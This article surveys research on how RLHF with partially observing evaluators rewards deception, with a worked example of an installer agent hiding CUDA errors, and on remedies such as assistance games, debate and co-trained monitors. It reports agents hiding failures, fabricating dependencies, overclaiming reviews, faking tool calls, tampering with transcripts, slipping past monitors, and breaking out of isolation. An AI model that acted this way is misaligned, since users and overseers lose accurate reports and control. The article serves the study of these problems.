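# Ways to remove the incentive to deceive evaluators who see only part of what an AI does: assistance games and the alternatives

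## Evaluators who see only part of what an AI does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a goal written by a programmer. AI companies have used RLHF and its variants to fine-tune ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude, as Lang, Foote and colleagues note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). The method works as intended only if the evaluator, the person or model whose judgments supply the training signal, can tell what the AI did. Often the evaluator sees only some of what happened, or cannot make sense of all of it, a condition known as partial observability. Such an evaluator gives high marks to work that looks good, so an AI can raise its marks by making its work look better, even if the work is no better.

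### How RLHF works

The standard version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour moment by moment). Having a person score everything the AI does would take far too many hours, so they had people judge a small sample and trained a second model to predict those judgments.

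1. The AI acts, at first more or less at random. The software selects pairs of short clips from its behaviour, each one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one. They may also declare a tie, or say that they cannot compare the two, in which case the software drops the pair.
3. The software fits a reward model, a neural network that gives a number to each moment of behaviour, so that its numbers predict the picks.
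4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle starts again.

The third step rests on a simple formula. If the reward model gives clip A a total of r_A and clip B a total of r_B, it predicts that the person will pick A with probability

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

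Equal totals give A 50%, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the network until these predictions match the recorded picks as closely as possible. The method needs little human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post presenting the work, about 900 picks and less than an hour of a person's time taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

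The reward model learns about good and bad behaviour only from the evaluators' picks, and each pick depends on what the person saw in the clip. Christiano and colleagues' formula allows for careless evaluators by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but if evaluators keep erring in the same direction because of what the clips leave out, collecting more clips of the same kind only reinforces the error.

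OpenAI encountered this kind of mistake in 2017. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. From that angle, a real grasp and an empty hand look much the same, so the evaluators' choices could not teach the reward model to prefer the real grasp. OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. It could do this because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

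### Three ways of seeing too little

The robot hand is an example of the simplest form of partial observability, in which the decisive event happens out of the evaluator's sight. Lang and colleagues base their analysis on another example, in which an agent runs commands to install graphics drivers and related software on a user's computer. A failed installation normally prints an error message, but the agent can redirect that message to /dev/null, which discards whatever it receives. The user judges the agent from the log. Without an error message, they cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or left the system untouched, however long they study the log. If they read a clean log optimistically, they will prefer the run with the hidden error to the run with the visible one.

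Current agents do something close to this. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to set up software projects. When a required component was missing, some agents created their own replacement, and the tests then passed. Anyone who saw only the test results would have thought the setup had succeeded. Telling agents not to replace missing components made this less common but did not stop it, though the samples were small.

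In the second form, the evaluator has the full record but not enough time to go through it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model also supplied an argument for its answer. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The model's share of correct answers barely changed. Training had taught the model to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, which a reader with more time could have checked against the passage.

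The logs of AI agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for the model to read in full, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it misled the user by either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. The user could have discovered this from the log, but reading the log is much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. The exact rates deserve some caution because they come from five scenarios that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding, as simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

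The third form is work beyond the evaluator's skill. Wen and colleagues also gave computer science and electronic engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them run their own tests. A pilot study had found that such evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. For training, Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in their dataset. After training, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, again with hardly any gain in correctness, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write programs that were partly wrong and harder to read but passed the tests the evaluators thought of. The training signal was a stand-in for human judgment, though a fairly good one. It correlated with the evaluators'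 verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

That last experiment does not clearly separate lack of time from lack of skill, since a weak programmer with a week might have found the faults. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. More time helps an evaluator with a long record to read, but not the user whose error message has vanished, and an expert evaluator is an option only where an expert exists. Lang and colleagues model events that the evaluator does not observe. Their mathematics covers limits of time and skill only if whatever a person skips or fails to understand is treated as unobserved.

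### Why the problem has grown

In 2017 an evaluator watched two clips and answered within three to five seconds. Developers now give a coding agent a task and later read its written report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 such reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit it described, but the user discovered that it didn't work only by restarting the server.

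The longest stretches of unsupervised work are getting longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from an Anthropic study for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The longest 0.1% of its uninterrupted work steps grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median step stayed at around 45 seconds, so most steps remain short enough to follow. The risk that evaluators miss something is concentrated in the few longest steps, which also give them the most to read.

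The number of transcripts, as well as their length, can keep an evaluator from reading everything. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in what should have been isolation coordinated to break into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the scoring of a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which covered roughly 1,300 transcripts. At least 96 of them showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are records of actions the agent had not taken. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts had been testing ways to tamper with those transcripts. Even an evaluator with time to read everything would have been misled by those 96, so reading everything is not a complete remedy.

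Meanwhile, human oversight may be getting weaker. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users have hardly any tools for following guidelines to "review" and "double-check", and that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight needs. Their position paper draws on research into automation in general.

### How this differs from an AI with hidden goals

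When evaluators see only part of what an AI does, the training signal rewards the misleading behaviour, and the AI needs no plan or wish to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues accordingly define deception by its effect on the evaluator's beliefs and on the score. Much other writing on deceptive AI concerns deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans a later takeover. In that case, the deception comes from a goal the system already has.

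Yang and colleagues cite an example from other researchers' work that illustrates the point well because it is hard to interpret as scheming. Developers trained a model called Qwen-AgentWorld to predict what software tools would return, and a judge scored the predictions. The model learned to insert assurances of success into the predicted output, which raised its scores without improving its accuracy.

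Wen and colleagues found direct evidence that the two problems call for different tools. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The same probe did no better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. This is one probe on one task, but it suggests that remedies should be tested on more than deliberately planted deception.

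The cause of deception is less certain in commercial models. OpenAI has attributed its model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues, who report this, found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They suspect, but did not test, that evaluators rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims completeness, so that training penalises disclosure. They also offer a rival explanation, that the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they claimed to have done. In that case, a better evaluator during training would have found nothing to correct.

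An incentive to deceive evaluators can also lead to hidden goals during training. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to game their reward on coding tasks also became misaligned in broader ways. This is a reason to remove the incentive early, even for someone whose main worry is scheming.

### Where one can intervene

The path from behaviour to training signal offers four places to intervene.

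- What the AI is trying to maximise. In an assistance game, human and AI share one reward function that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn it while acting.
- How the training process interprets feedback. Belief-aware RLHF reads each judgment as being about what the evaluator believed had happened, and infers their values from that.
- What the evaluator gets to see. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the evaluator, who acts as judge. AI critics point out faults in the work that the evaluator might miss. Audits examine part of the work in full. Delayed feedback postpones the judgment until the consequences have had time to show.
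- What the model has to report. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) looks for ways to make a model say what it knows when the evaluator cannot check the answer.

Assistance games and belief-aware RLHF change how the AI or the training process accounts for the evaluator's limited view, and can do so without showing the evaluator more. The other proposals try to give the evaluator the missing information, as the white lines did in the robot hand example.

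Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that modelling the evaluator's beliefs requires someone to specify in advance what the evaluator might believe, which is hard to do for open-ended work in ordinary language. They also object that an agent can learn to evade a fixed monitor of its behaviour. In their experiments with small models, deception under such a monitor first fell, then rose sharply once the agent found wordings that the monitor let through. They therefore train the monitor alongside the agent and use a separate model to check the monitor's accusations. Training a model to confess has a different weakness, since it depends on the model recognising and disclosing its own faults.

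## How partial observation becomes an incentive to deceive

An evaluator who sees a clean log may well suspect that the agent hid a failure, and mark it down. Lang and colleagues proved that RLHF can reward deception even when the evaluator accounts for this possibility. Standard training treats the evaluator's judgment of what they believe happened as a judgment of what did happen.

### The evaluator's beliefs in the model

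The model represents one possible course of a task as a sequence of states, s, where each state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The true return, G(s), is the sum of the rewards along that sequence. The agent sees every state, while the evaluator sees only what an observation function, O, produces from it. In the installer example, O turns each state into a line of the log or into nothing.

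Different courses of events can produce the same observations, so the evaluator has to guess what happened. The belief matrix, B, is a table of these guesses, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that course of events after seeing that observation, so each row adds up to 1. Lang and colleagues' general results assume nothing else about B, so they hold whether the guesses are shrewd, gullible or biased.

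An evaluator who sees observation o expects the return

(B·G)(o) = the sum, over every course of events s, of B(s | o) × G(s).

Shown two clips with observations o and o′, they pick the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])),

where β measures how reliably they pick whichever they think is better. With β = 1 this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, except that the evaluator now compares expected returns under their beliefs.

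Standard RLHF ignores this difference. It fits a return function to the picks as though the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the frequency of each pick reveals how far apart two clips are in the evaluator's estimation, and the training process attributes that gap to the events themselves. If observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, the return function it infers is

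G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

give or take a constant that has no effect on which policy comes out best. This is the apparent return. Averaging it over everything a policy might bring about gives J_obs, just as averaging the true return gives J. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, RLHF therefore produces a policy that maximises J_obs.

J averages the value of what happens, while J_obs averages the value of what the evaluator believes happened. When the evaluator sees everything, the two are the same and RLHF recovers the right policy. Otherwise, they can differ. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same inferred return function by treating standard RLHF as a method that assumes the wrong beliefs "and hopes for the best". Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that adjusts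 the AI directly to fit the evaluator's choices, and find that dropping the separate reward model makes no difference.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's overestimates and underestimates separately. The overestimation error of a course of events, E+, is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E−, is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true return, or zero if it does not. Averaging each error over the courses of events that a policy produces gives the policy's overall overestimation and underestimation errors.

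The paper then defines two faults, each relative to a reference policy. In the theorem, the reference policy is a policy that is best by the evaluator's true values.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower J.

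The first definition follows Park and colleagues, who define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The second covers an agent that gives up real value to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare this agent to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

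Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. If a policy is optimal according to RLHF but not by the evaluator's true values, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not have selected.

The proof is short.

1. For any course of events, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E+ − E− equals G_obs − G. The same holds for averages: a policy's average overestimation minus its average underestimation equals J_obs − J.
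2. Compared with the truly optimal policy, the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Its value of J_obs − J is therefore higher.
3. Average overestimation minus average underestimation must then be higher too, which can happen only if overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.
4. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

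The theorem follows almost directly from the earlier result that RLHF maximises J_obs. It doesn't show how much true value is lost, and it describes the end point of ideal training, which a real training run may never reach. It also assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If they can look different on different occasions, as they would under randomly timed spot checks, the step from the evaluator's choices to G_obs is no longer valid.

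RLHF rewards a policy for looking good, whether or not that appearance is accurate, so the theorem also does not imply that RLHF rewards inaccuracy as such. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the selected policy is poor but looks even worse than it is, and others in which it is optimal but looks even better than it is.

### The installer example in numbers

In the installer example, the agent first installs the graphics drivers, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. A successful installation earns 10 points and a failed one loses 5. If the installation fails and the agent has redirected the error message, the user loses a further r points because they dislike hidden failures. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent has redirected error messages.

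The chance that the CUDA installation succeeds is p. The user's suspicion, p_H, is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log confirms the drivers and then shows nothing more. They give the remaining probability, 1 − p_H, to the agent having stopped after the drivers. Suppose that p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1.

The possible outcomes are then worth the following:

- Drivers and CUDA both installed: 1 + 10 = 11.
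- Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error visible: 1 − 5 = −4.
- Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error hidden: 1 − 5 − 1 = −5.
- Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted: 1.

The last two leave identical logs. The user values that log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A hidden failure is the worst outcome on the list, but it looks 2 points better than a visible one. With β = 1, the user would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% if they knew what had happened.

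Averaging over success and failure gives the value of each policy.

| Policy | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with honest logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Honest logging is the best policy, but hiding errors looks a full point better, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation. (Policies that skip the drivers do worse than all three on true value, and worse on apparent value too.)

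Li and colleagues restate Lang and colleagues' result as a bound. An inferior policy can look best only if it adds at least as much evaluation error as it loses in true value. Here, hiding errors adds 1.5 points of evaluation error and loses 0.5 points of true value, which gives it a 1-point advantage in training. The bound also helps to set a penalty for deception that a monitor detects. Li and colleagues' condition for removing the incentive to deceive would require an average penalty of more than 1.5 points here, although anything above 1 would be enough.

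How suspicious must the user be before honesty pays? The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. Hiding wins if the quiet log looks better than the visible error:

1 − p_H × (5 + r) > −4, which means p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so hiding benefits the agent unless the user is at least about 83% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success, p, which affects only how much the agent gains by hiding. The penalty for hidden failures lowers the user's marks in proportion to their suspicion, so a user who dislikes hidden failures more needs less suspicion to make hiding unprofitable. The threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and to 10% at r = 45. If the user doesn't mind hidden failures (r = 0), hiding benefits the agent at any level of suspicion short of certainty. The user is still misled but loses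 nothing by their own values, so the theorem does not apply.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training a reward model on a simulated user's choices and finding the policy that scored highest under it. With the values above, the agent learned to hide errors. When they varied the penalty and the suspicion, the agent switched to honest logging exactly at the values given by the formula. The simulated user followed the assumptions behind the formula exactly, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real users.

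The user always assumes a 50% chance that a log showing nothing after the drivers conceals a failure. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, every such log conceals one, but the user's estimate doesn't change.

### Why more suspicion is not a general remedy

Suspicion above the threshold solves the problem in the example when p = 0.5, but it causes a different one when the CUDA installation is unlikely to work. Suppose that p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9, with r still at 1. Stopping after the drivers is now the best choice and is worth 1 point, but it leaves a quiet log, which the suspicious user values at −4.4. RLHF instead selects an honest attempt at CUDA, which is worth −2.5 and which the user values correctly. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail so that the user can see it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, and it scores 3.5 points less than stopping.

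No level of suspicion works here. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is best, but hiding errors always looks better. This is because hiding errors produces the suspicious log only when the installation fails, while stopping produces it every time.

Lang and colleagues' second example shows overjustification in a more familiar form. An agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace. The agent can turn on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long record that the user would rather not see. The installation succeeds half the time. Counting only what happens after Python is installed, a success earns 5 points, or 4 with verbose logging, and a failure loses 1.

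A quiet log can now mean either that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried to install it. Which behavior RLHF selects depends on how likely the user thinks it is that a quiet log means success.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value if the user's trust is 10% | Apparent value if the user's trust is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
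| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the user is distrustful, the agent produces verbose logs, which reduce true value by half a point. The agent doesn't install NumPy for a trusting user, because it gets credit for the installation anyway and avoids the risk of a visible error. The switch comes at 30% trust, and RLHF doesn't select default logging, the best policy, on either side of it. The results of Lang and colleagues' experiments mostly matched the formula, but in four settings the agent chose verbose logging when the formula predicted that it would stop.

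Under the formal definitions, stopping with a trusting user is both overjustification and deceptive inflation. Average underestimation falls from 0.25 to zero, but only because no quiet success remains to be underestimated. Few people would call that justifying oneself, so the formal concept of overjustification is somewhat broader than its name suggests.

The same incentives apply to events outside the agent's control. In another example, a task sometimes starts in a bad state. Depending on the rewards, training favours either a policy that conceals the bad start or one that accepts a loss to reveal a good start.

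### What the model leaves out

The largest omission in Lang and colleagues' model is communication, because observations depend only on the state of the environment. The installer can affect the log, since a hidden failure and a visible failure are different states, but it cannot write the user a message. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising, but deliberately set this case aside. Debate, AI critics and attempts to elicit what a model knows all rely on such messages, so the theorem neither supports them nor rules them out. One could count a message as part of the state, but B would then have to specify what the evaluator believes after every possible message, including how much they trust the sender.

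The evaluator in the model also knows nothing about the policy beyond their fixed beliefs. If they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. Giving the training process the evaluator's beliefs is a weaker remedy, because their choices may never reveal some differences in what they value.

Lang and colleagues describe their assumption about how people choose as optimistic. Real evaluators do not reliably favour the option with the higher expected return, and practical problems could be at least as bad as those in the model. Evaluators also cannot always solve the problem by answering differently. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions in which no pattern of answers leads training to single out the best one. The first action leads to an outcome the evaluator can recognise, and the other two lead to outcomes that look alike to the evaluator. The best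 action is one of these two, but it occasionally produces the recognisable outcome instead. If the evaluator's choices favour the shared appearance, training selects the other look-alike action, which produces that appearance every time. If the choices go against it, training selects the first action.

Finally, the model does not cover what happens after the interaction ends. *RLHS* (2025) argues that an evaluator's failure to predict later consequences is a separate problem from partial observation, because the harm often comes from what a user does with the AI's answer. An evaluator could see everything the AI did and still misjudge its consequences.

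### Evidence from language models

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest match to the installer. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of the four tasks, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error.

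Over repeated rounds of training, the assistant learned to avoid mentioning that the booking had failed. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user really wanted to travel, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. Before training, the model was almost entirely well behaved on this task. Across the tasks, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues traced the result to the feedback, so they expected other training methods to produce it too, and a preliminary test with a different method supported this.

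The experiment supports the prediction that hiding failures can be rewarded, but it does not test the formula. The assistant talked to the user, which the installer cannot do, and another language model played the user. The experiment also leaves open how often real customers would reward a false confirmation, and for how long.

In another experiment, Williams and colleagues used a task resembling therapy and made only 2% of users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them this encouragement while treating everyone else properly. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

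Williams and colleagues found some passages in the trained models' private reasoning that were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models justified whatever behavior training had rewarded. This fits a definition of deception based on effects rather than intent.

The main evidence with human evaluators comes from Wen and colleagues. On the reading task, people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF with a reward model built for that task. They also did so after RLHF with a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. In that case, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators were as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer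 on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward signal was the cause.

These results need a serious qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible during training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software cut each passage so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. The model could therefore rarely determine the right answer, and the reward model had no sound basis for rewarding correct answers.

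Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original, and reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had before. This weakens their claim that the missing text fully explains the original result, because the newer model or the added reasoning must have played some part.

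The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the published paper does not mention the restriction. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, in which the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

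The corrected experiment changes what the reading results show. A reward model that sees an argument without the passage is an extreme case of partial observability, and the model trained with that reward model became more persuasive but not more accurate, much as the theory predicts. The results are a poor guide to how much deception an ordinary RLHF pipeline produces, because a competent developer would try to show the reward model the passage. The programming results have held up somewhat better, though no one in this exchange has retested them.

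More recent experiments study agents. Li and colleagues trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-playing, web search and online shopping tasks, with rewards that depended mainly on the final outcome, and report that several forms of deception emerged. Studies of commercial agents, such as those by Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, find many false or misleading reports. But these studies examine finished products, so they cannot show whether training on partial observations was the cause.

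## What assistance games change, and what they cost

RLHF trains an AI to behave in ways that human evaluators rate highly. In an assistance game, the AI and the human receive the same reward, but only the human knows how that reward depends on what happens. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) states the idea as three principles: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

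### The rules of the game

Early theory assumed that the human and the assistant could both see the whole situation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, drop that assumption. Their game consists of:

- States of the world, which change from step to step depending on what both players do.
- One reward function for both players. The reward depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter, θ, that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the assistant knows only how likely each value is.
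- Separate observations. After each step, the human and the assistant each get their own partial view of the new state, and each player's actions can affect what the other sees.

Each player acts on what they have seen and done so far. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns a higher expected total reward. If the human follows a fixed policy, which may be far from optimal, the assistant's best response is the policy that earns the highest expected total reward when paired with it.

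A thumbs-up in this game is one of the human's actions. It adds nothing to the reward by itself, but it gives the assistant evidence about θ. Corrections work the same way. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a Minecraft experiment in which an assistant built the walls of a house too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others.

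Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's success depends on the true reward rather than the feedback. Giving the human a false belief doesn't help the assistant unless it improves what the human does next. In the installer example, the assistant would rank its options by true value, so honest logging would come first.

### Why the assistant turns the logs on

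Emmons and colleagues give their own small example. An assistant works on a remote machine with logging switched off. It can install CUDA with logging off or switch logging on first, and the installation succeeds half the time either way. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Not running it earns 0.

Without logs, the experiment has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the human should not run it, and both players get 0. With logs, the human runs the experiment only after a success, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this will expose its failures.

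Suppose the assistant could also print a false success message and the human would believe it. Emmons and colleagues don't include this option. The human would run the experiment every time, and both players would get −0.5. An evaluator grading only the log would give the false message the highest score.

Logging is the better choice here, however the human interprets missing logs. It yields 0.5, while without logs a cautious human gets 0 and an optimistic one gets −0.5. Under RLHF, by contrast, the installer's honesty depended on how suspicious the user was.

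However, the assistant reveals errors only because the human can use that information. If the installation succeeded 95% of the time, a human without logs would run the experiment anyway and get an average payoff of 0.85, against 0.95 with logs. If reading the logs lowered the human's payoff by more than that 0.1 difference, the optimal assistant would leave them off. If the human had no decision left to make and didn't care about being told, the assistant would have no reason to reveal or hide a failure. The example also leaves out learning, since both players know the payoffs from the start.

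### The assistant needs to know what the human saw

When the assistant does have to learn θ, it needs a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each human action for each possible value of θ. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in a value of θ after watching the human is proportional to

(prior probability of θ) × (probability of the human's actions if θ is true).

The human model supplies the second factor. If the assistant wrongly models the human as having seen everything, it misreads the feedback the same way RLHF does. Lang and colleagues treat RLHF as an assistance problem in which the human can only state preferences.

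In the installer example, an assistant that believes the user sees every failure will infer from their choices that hiding an error is worth 2 points to them, when it actually leaves them 1 point worse off. It will then hide errors to please the user. The user's later behaviour may not correct the mistake. If they go on to run an experiment that needs CUDA, the assistant will assume they know CUDA is missing and infer that they don't mind the experiment failing.

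Assistance games change the AI's objective so that it is no longer rewarded for approval itself, but this protects the user only if the model of the user accurately represents their view of events.

### The human needs to know the assistant

Emmons and colleagues show that the human can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world if the assistant follows a fixed policy and the human knows both that policy and the rules of the game. Calibrated means that things they consider 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment. Its choices then have known probabilities, so the human can form these beliefs by ordinary inference.

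This holds even when the assistant withholds information, because the human knows when it would do so. Withholding leaves the human less certain but not systematically wrong, so Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. The human needs only a calibrated prior over the policies the assistant might follow, not full knowledge of its policy. If the assistant keeps learning, it is enough for the human to know its starting policy and its rule for updating.

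Even the weaker condition is hard for an ordinary user to meet. Someone who has used the same product for months may have fairly accurate expectations of it, but the next update can make them wrong.

The same knowledge would fix plain RLHF, since apparent value equals true value when the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Such an evaluator may be wrong about a single run, but their errors cancel out over all the policy's runs. If the user knows that the installer hides its errors, a quiet log can only mean a hidden failure, worth −5. The policy's apparent value then falls from 4.5 to its true value, 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is less than the 3.5 for honest logging. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic and point out that the evaluator could grade correctly without observing anything, by working out the policy's value.

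Calibrated beliefs thus come from an assumption about the human, and an assistance game deserves no special credit for them.

### Why a well-aligned assistant may still hide things

Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that shares the human's goals should sometimes obstruct the human's view. They count an action as observation interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if anyone holding the first could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state.

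An assistant may interfere to pass on something only it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the CUDA versions available to install. Only some work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. It cannot send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that a human who takes the list at face value picks one that works. In this game, every optimal pair of policies involves interference.

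Whether the human has lost information depends on what they know about the assistant. Someone who knows that it removes incompatible versions can infer from a shortened list which versions are compatible, while someone who doesn't know how it chose the entries just has less information. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one judges whole policies in this way, there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere. They also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, even by the stricter test of single actions. The second result covers few of the worrying cases, because those usually arise when the assistant knows something the human doesn't.

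An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what they want. In another example, a human chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand of chip. Both computers use ordinary processors, so if the assistant showed them accurately, the human's choice would reveal only their brand preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals which kind of processor the human prefers, which matters for later jobs. Most people would call this a trick, although it serves the human's interests. The human could make it unnecessary by using their choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors", but Emmons and colleagues consider such a convention implausible.

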